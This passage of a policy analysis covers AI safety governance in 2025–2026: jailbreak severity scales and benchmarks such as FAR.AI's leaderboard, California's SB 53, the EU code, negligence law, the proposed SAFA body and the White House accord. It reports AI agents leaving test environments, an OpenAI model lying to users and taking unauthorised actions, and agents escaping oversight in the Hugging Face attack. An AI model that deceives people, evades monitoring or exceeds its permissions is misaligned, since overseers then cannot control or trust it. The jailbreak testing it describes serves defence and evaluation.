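Under both texts, a jailbreak's severity falls as other tools improve. There is a good case for this. If graders compared every jailbreak with the tools of 2021, most would eventually look critical, and the scale would no longer help developers decide which to fix first. Blocking a model from doing what many others do freely also hinders defenders. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws, and that a model should be free to find flaws that many widely available models can also find.

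Log4Shell became less useful to attackers largely because defenders learned to detect and repair it. But a jailbreak's score also falls to zero when attackers can get equal help from another model, even though nobody is safer.

Suppose the best attack tools available to everyone rate 50 on a measure of ability, and a jailbroken model rates 60. Two years later, the tools rate 80 and a jailbroken model rates 90. The capability gain is 10 on both dates, even though an attacker can do much more on the second. If one developer then releases a model that rates 90 with safeguards anyone can bypass, the gain from jailbreaking a rival's equally capable model drops to zero. According to Tom's Hardware, models with fewer safeguards are among the alternatives that lower a score, so the least careful developer could make everyone else's failures look harmless. The Forum's 2025 report on thresholds warned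 of a similar "risk creep".

The scale could compare jailbreaks with the tools available at a fixed date, as Anthropic's 2025 threshold for biological weapons does. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for the draft from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The CVSS base score does not change over time, so Log4Shell still has the maximum of 10, while other parts of the system adjust for current threats. A jailbreak scale could likewise report both the gain over today's tools and the gain over those of a fixed year, which would let developers set priorities without hiding a general rise in danger.

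### Testing whole models

A severity scale rates a single jailbreak after someone has found it, so a developer can't use it before launch to judge how easily attackers will find others. Tests of a model's overall resistance are more useful for deciding whether to release it, and two prominent ones existed by the summer of 2026.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. People from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and several universities worked on it. The benchmark grades a model's answers to hazardous requests, then applies jailbreaks and grades it again. The difference between the two scores is called the "Resilience Gap". A model that answered safely 90 per cent of the time in ordinary use and 70 per cent under attack would have a gap of 20 percentage points. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than in ordinary use.

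This is useful evidence that ordinary safety scores overstate how well a model will resist attacks. But it puts little pressure on any particular developer. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results without naming the systems, so customers can't use them to choose a safer model and journalists can't use them to criticise a release. In February, MLCommons (2026) listed further work on the benchmark, including attacks in code that others could reproduce and check.

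FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers before release, named the models it assessed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The researchers started with more than 60 publicly documented techniques. They ran 1,000 random combinations of these and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

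| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The model the government had forced offline in June was one of the two that resisted every attack in July. The results don't contradict the Amazon report, since a narrow jailbreak can succeed where no universal one has. They also don't show that the two stronger models are secure. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that others found in GPT-5.6 Sol. The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools.

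Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI built it entirely from defences that the better-defended developers already use. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently falls short of it, so the Forum would struggle to adopt the same minimum by consensus. FAR.AI needed nobody's consent to publish the standard, but it cannot make developers comply.

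A capability score falls as attackers' alternatives improve. FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks partly avoids this problem, because a model that fails an attack still fails even if a rival is equally weak. The minimum standard can also rise as leading developers adopt better defences.

### Who gives the rating

The scores involve enough judgement that it matters who assigns them. Developers now assign them themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Both writers have a stake in the argument, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply.

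They support Anthropic's draft and want developers to publish their rubrics, with independent experts available to hear appeals. For the longer term, they propose a separate organisation to receive reports, rate them consistently, warn every affected developer and publish figures on how long fixes take. They compare it to the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

Outside graders would need a developer's most sensitive information, including working jailbreaks and details of its defences. The developer could object to this, but choosing and vetting the graders carefully would be a better response than leaving the developer as the only judge. A published scale would help even without a new organisation, because a researcher could show which score she disputes. A dispute about capability gain would be easiest to settle if the grader also named the other models it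 had used for comparison.

### The five tests so far

No shared scale existed when Fable 5 was launched and then suspended, so none could have influenced either decision. The timing of the later texts suggests that the Forum adopted much of a draft by one of its members. Members had used different rubrics, many of them private, so a common rating would be new to most of them.

According to published accounts, the framework does not oblige a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model within any set time after a critical rating. A requirement to accept outside reports of jailbreaks would demand more of several companies than they do now. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google DeepMind and Meta belong to the Forum, either directly or through a parent company.

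In the June episode, a government order caused Anthropic 19 days of lost access and led to a classifier that blocks more harmless work. The Forum warns against relying on version 1.0 of the scale, so we shouldn't expect it to have delayed a release yet.

FAR.AI's results could be a baseline for a later comparison. Three of the four models it tested came from Forum members, and the safeguards on two of those held. The third, Google's, did much worse than those two and somewhat better than Grok 4.5, whose developer, xAI, is not a member. If FAR.AI repeats the test after members adopt a final version of the scale, it could check whether Google's safeguards have improved more than xAI's. The answer would be tentative with so few models, and a public ranking might itself have pushed both companies to improve.

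When Anthropic presented the draft, it also promised to give the government earlier access to models and to warn it promptly of serious jailbreaks. It said it hoped these would become the basis for industry-wide rules. The scale could affect releases if the government named a severity level in an order like June's, or if developers listed the ratings of known jailbreaks in their system cards at launch.

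## Laws and courts that use industry practice as a yardstick

A voluntary standard gains force when a legislature, a court or a consumer-protection agency uses it to judge companies, including those that did not help write it. The main American example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the review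 of test results before deployment.

The first item on the list is how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define the last phrase or name any body whose texts would count. It also requires only a description, so a company could probably comply by writing that it considers the Frontier Model Forum's papers and uses what it finds helpful. But if it wrote that it follows a particular paper, it would be legally bound to do so, because the law penalises a company that departs from its own framework.

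A company must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. For large developers, the report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Under the version of the law in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in what they disclose.

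A company may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exemption for violating the framework.

Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in more than that in a day. The fine alone would rarely persuade a developer to postpone a valuable launch, though an investigation or a public finding that it broke the law might cost it much more.

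### What was new for companies

The legislature openly built on what companies already did. It wrote in its findings that the major developers had voluntarily established published frameworks as "an industry best practice", but some developers' reporting was still inconsistent or insufficient. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 and likewise said it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

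The White House commitments set no deadline for reports, but SB 53 does. The law counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore probably could not avoid the deadline by calling a public launch a preview.

Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, which could help a safety researcher who can't persuade her managers to allow another month of testing.

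SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than several company frameworks. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exception by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. Company frameworks that measure danger against all existing tools allow that argument.

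### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

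OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, although OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

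The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public. The dispute still shows how the law can affect a company that writes its own framework. A court could now decide what OpenAI's framework required, whereas before 2026 the company could have settled the question by explaining what it had meant.

That gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises twelve weeks of outside testing and does ten, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does two. The first has broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice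 and be honest about it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and distinct from the later code on labelling AI-generated media. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and charities. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

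Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the EU AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code refers repeatedly to the state of the art, including in its requirements for signatories' frameworks and model evaluations. It defines best practice as what developers accept among themselves, and treats the state of the art as more demanding. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test merely by showing that its competitors use the same one. SB 53, by contrast, requires companies only to describe how they incorporate formal standards and industry consensus.

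| Subject | Company practice before the laws | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025 | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Report on a new model | Usual, but sometimes after launch | Public summary by launch | Detailed report to the AI Office, normally by launch |
| Outside evaluators | Some companies used them | Disclose how far they were involved | Required, with exceptions |
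| Unacceptable risk | The company's own rule applied | The company's own rule applies | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Serious incidents | Seldom reported | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | Deadlines depend on the harm |

The requirement for outside evaluators differs most from what companies did before, since many had treated outside tests as optional. A company can skip these tests if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Each signatory still defines what risk it considers acceptable, so the rule on unacceptable risk is less strict than it looks, although the AI Office can challenge the definition.

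*Regulating AI Agents* credits the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse and theft, but warns that developers' discretion and their role in setting standards could weaken the constraints. Both the demands and the discretion appear in the finished code, whose drafters added a duty that several companies lacked but let the companies choose the level of risk that triggers it.

### Industry custom in negligence law

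A developer that obeys every statute can still be sued for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. American courts have long decided how much weight to give an industry's own practices, and the best-known ruling on this question involved tugboats.

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs on the route had heard the forecasts and taken shelter. The tugs' owners argued that going without a radio could not be careless, because tug companies did not generally supply them.

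In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, a US appeals court ruled against the owners of tugboats that had no working radios and lost their barges in a storm. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio was cheap and could have saved the barges. Industry custom is therefore evidence of what a careful company does, but the court makes the final decision.

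If a developer followed every Frontier Model Forum guideline and its model still helped someone attack a hospital, the developer could present its compliance as evidence of care. The injured patients could reply that the guidelines required little and that a cheap extra safeguard would have stopped the attack. They would have a stronger case if another developer already used that safeguard, as some tug operators had radios. Such plaintiffs could draw heavily on the study by Stelling and colleagues, which identifies the companies that have already made each of the stronger commitments.

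A developer that ignored the guidelines would have a weaker defense, because it would have to explain why it skipped steps that its competitors thought sensible. It could still win, since the patients would have to prove that those steps would have prevented the attack, and the developer might show that it had done something equally good instead. Breaching its own framework could also count against it. American courts often let juries consider a company's breach of its internal safety rules, but many are reluctant to treat those rules as the legal standard, since that would punish companies for setting high standards.

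Hand later put his reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Suppose that two more weeks of testing would cost a developer $3 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The testing would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so skipping it would be negligent even if every competitor skipped it. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving would be $1 million and the developer could reasonably skip it.

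Nobody can estimate *P*, the probability of harm, with much confidence for a new AI model. Without that estimate, a judge or jury may rely more heavily on what other developers do, so industry guidelines could matter more in practice than the *T.J. Hooper* ruling suggests. No court is known to have applied the ruling to the release of a frontier model.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that misleads customers about something likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company that voluntarily promises to follow a code can therefore break the law by ignoring it.

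The FTC has used this power to enforce an industry code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over claims that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, including a claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body it belonged to. The FTC could seek a penalty that large because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

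An AI safety pledge would be harder to enforce in this way. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false, and customers may never have read a commitment made at a summit. A company can also make a promise honestly and later withdraw it publicly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over a frontier developer's safety pledge.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of putting profit over public safety (Andhov 2026, *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?*). According to Tokenfeed's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Building Something That Works Too Well*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI gave 1 to 2 per cent of its computing power to safety after promising 20 per cent. OpenAI made such a promise in July 2023, covering the computing power it had secured by then. If Tokenfeed's account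 is accurate, Florida has asked a court to consider a numerical safety pledge, though OpenAI made that pledge alone and not through an industry body.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The tug owners made a similar argument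 in 1932, but sharing a problem with their whole industry did not excuse them.

The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The older laws are broader than SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under the unfair competition law, the state can challenge misleading statements without proving harm on that scale. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to install monitoring and secure testing environments, and to pay $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Penalties for twenty misleading statements would be at most $50,000, whereas counting a million misled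 customers could bring the total to $2.5 billion.

Private groups can use the unfair competition law too, although they must show that they lost money or property. In November 2026, four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Four of the five companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so membership has not protected them from being sued.

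Courts can also order companies to hand over evidence, which no industry forum can do. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that it has received mostly public material and redacted messages. If it gets internal records, they could show whether written safety rules affected the company's decisions.

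### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of laws like SB 53 see them as a minimum standard. Careful companies write down a practice and the legislature makes it compulsory, so other companies can no longer save money by skipping it. The law also makes it harder for a careful company to drop the practice when a rival catches up. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, warning that developers might otherwise scale back their safety programmes to compete.

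Critics say industry practice can limit how strict laws are, because legislators may settle for whatever the industry already accepts. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, called SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as its sponsor's attempt to move away from direct mandates and rely on disclosure. Newsom then presented the new law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

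New York's experience supports the critics. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill because it required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law and replaced the limit on releases with a requirement to publish frameworks. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents (72 hours) and created an oversight office. Illinois goes further than both states on verification by requiring outside audits, whereas California requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

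It is less clear that the companies' frameworks caused the ceiling. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before California's legislature passed SB 1047, so the frameworks did not stop legislators from asking for more. The governor's veto stopped the bill. California also had money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. A governor worried about driving that investment away might have preferred a disclosure law even without the frameworks, though they did give him a respectable alternative to sign.

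The European code shows that a text based on company practice can go beyond that practice. So far, the American laws have set a minimum for what developers must publish and something close to a maximum for what they must do before a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes changing this by having federal agencies turn the best industry practices into formal standards and hold every company to them. The agencies could then raise the minimum without waiting for the least careful company to agree.

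### Signs of a changed release process

Companies have responded to these laws by writing separate compliance documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI also explains its compliance in a separate governance framework. Separate documents may simply make regulators' work easier. They could also let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the text that the state can fine it for breaking, although it still can't legally lie about how it manages catastrophic risk.

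Google DeepMind made a more substantive revision in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a dangerous scale. Two months earlier, the European code had listed harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and Google had signed the code. The timing is consistent with the code having influenced the revision, but Google credited its own research, and it had been studying manipulation for some time. A new threshold could eventually restrict a release, though none is known to have done so.

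No developer is known to have delayed or narrowed a release because of SB 53 or the code of practice, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that critics thought SB 53 required. Other kinds of law have affected where companies release models. In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle both images and text from the European Union, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, but that dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training.

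Any such change might be hard to see from outside. The detailed model reports under the European code go to the AI Office, and SB 53 exempts companies' summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. From January 2027 California must publish yearly reports on safety incidents, but these will contain only anonymised totals. A regulator could therefore learn long before the public that a company had postponed a launch to comply with its framework.

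## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House accord

None of the American state laws gives an outside body the power to pass or fail a model before its release. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with that power. TechCentral reports that it would test the most capable models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and deceptive or autonomous behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold most seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

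At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would apply to open and closed models from any country, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could slow the whole industry if needed.

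The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly welcomed the proposal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which would have the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Under Hassabis's plan, a developer could ignore a bad result until the tests became compulsory.

### How the government dropped out

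The White House considered a joint public-private body and drafted an executive order for it. The work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026).

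The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to slow down. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the joint work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Published accounts of their plan don't mention Hassabis's second stage, in which a model would have to pass the tests.

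### Reported tasks and open questions

The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This could close gaps in the 2023 pledges, such as the lack of a deadline for system cards.

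Incident reports would need a shared definition of an incident. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. If one company counts every attempt to leave a test environment and another counts only successful break-ins, the more careful company will look worse.

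The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional evaluations. If SAFA only sets standards for other testers, it will depend on developers to give those testers enough time and access.

SAFA's membership and its definition of a frontier model are also undecided. 李 reports that the first assessments would probably not cover Meta or many open-source developers, though they could be included later if one of their models reaches SAFA's threshold. The founders would therefore help set the threshold that determines which of their rivals are assessed. As with the Partnership on AI's guidance, a company with a strong open model would have good reason to argue that the model falls just below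 the threshold.

The working group considered two former White House technology advisers for chief executive, Sriram Krishnan, who served under Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who served under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well but could face conflicts of interest. METR evaluates frontier models, so Barnes might help set the qualifications for work her own organisation does. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

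By early December 2026, no launch had been confirmed. Some aggregator sites say SAFA already exists, but no announcement from the three companies supports this. Reporting on the September plan relies on unnamed sources, and The Next Web, which published Stan's article, had not independently verified the plan. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

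### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. With few exceptions, a firm that sells securities to the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. FINRA can also bar individual brokers from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine, over failures that included outages and misleading information.

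FINRA's authority depends on a public regulator, the SEC, which approves FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI authority with the power to stop releases might face similar legal challenges if no government agency supervised it.

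| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | SEC | US government | None at first |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Undecided |
| Control of the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | A board with an independent majority | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once testing is compulsory | Not set out |

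In the earlier example of two developers, only a penalty, not a promise, could make them wait once being first was worth more than waiting. FINRA can impose penalties. SAFA, as reported, could make each founder more confident that the other two would wait, but it could do little about a developer that did not join.

Penalties can be added to voluntary standards later. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends FINRA as a model along with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid. Power companies founded NERC in 1968 after a large blackout, and for decades they followed its standards voluntarily. In 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress responded in 2005, 37 years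 after NERC's founding, by making the existing standards enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million a day and a federal regulator in charge.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after news of SAFA broke, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Each signatory made four commitments:

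1. to establish internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that stop models from hacking other systems unintentionally;
2. to give an internal team the power to check these controls and make sure that somebody fixes any problems;
3. to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
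4. to have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive the reviewers' reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

None of the four commitments sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. They could still affect releases by giving some people the job of objecting. How much that helps depends on when those people see the evidence and what they examine. An auditor who reports after launch can't affect the decision to launch, and one who confirms only that a monitoring system exists may have as little effect as Responsible Care's auditors seem to have had.

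White House officials met the signatories on 3 December to discuss deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance |

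The companies may thus hire auditors before SAFA exists to say who is qualified. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the companies' freedom to choose auditors an advantage because it avoids slow government licensing. But an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract may hesitate to criticise a launch. SAFA's proposed qualifications could reduce this problem if they covered auditors' independence as well as their technical skill.

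Cato suggests that the FTC could enforce the accord as a public promise. It also notes that nobody has said which agency would decide whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. A new developer could decline to sign. Courts might eventually treat the accord as industry custom and hold that developer to it, but this would require a lawsuit.

Other texts from late 2026 are less specific. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles developed after that meeting. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, they include requirements that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans always stay in control. It would be hard to show that any particular release broke them. 10 Downing Street's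 *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion among the G20 countries, and these may be easier to test a release against.

### Whose rules restricted releases in 2026

Companies held back or limited several models in 2026 without a shared authority. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level and the safeguards attached to it came from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

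OpenAI also cited its own standard when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Fladgate reports that the model was adept at lying to users in tests, and that OpenAI had to weigh its persistence in finishing tasks against its tendency to take unauthorised actions. Greater persistence makes a model more useful, so two careful companies could reasonably strike different balances. A shared standard could narrow the difference by setting a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in an agreed test. No shared standard set such a limit in September, and the White House accord, signed on 29 September, doesn't either.

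The timing doesn't rule out every outside influence on OpenAI. By 28 September it had spent weeks discussing common standards with its rivals, and its agents' break-ins had drawn the attention of several governments. It may have expected harsher criticism for a bad release than it would have a year earlier. But that expectation would have come from public pressure, which OpenAI would probably have felt without any talks about SAFA.

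Anthropic also slowed down, pushing back its release schedule for frontier models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. For its next model, it delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei did not attribute this delay to any particular incident and described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents them as first steps towards principles he wants Congress to make law.

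| Decision | Reason the company gave | Whose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export controls | US government |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, September | Critical level for cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Model fell short of the company's bar | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, announced in November | Its chief executive's principles for slower development | Anthropic |

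None of the companies in these cases cited a rule that developers had agreed among themselves. One case resulted from a government order, and the others from the companies' own policies.

Another decision shows how easily a company can leave a shared practice. For about two years, most major developers had voluntarily let government testers examine new models before or shortly after release. Fladgate reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, a first for a major model. Anthropic broke no rule, though critics could call this a departure from normal practice. A written commitment to outside testing would at least have forced it to explain an exception.

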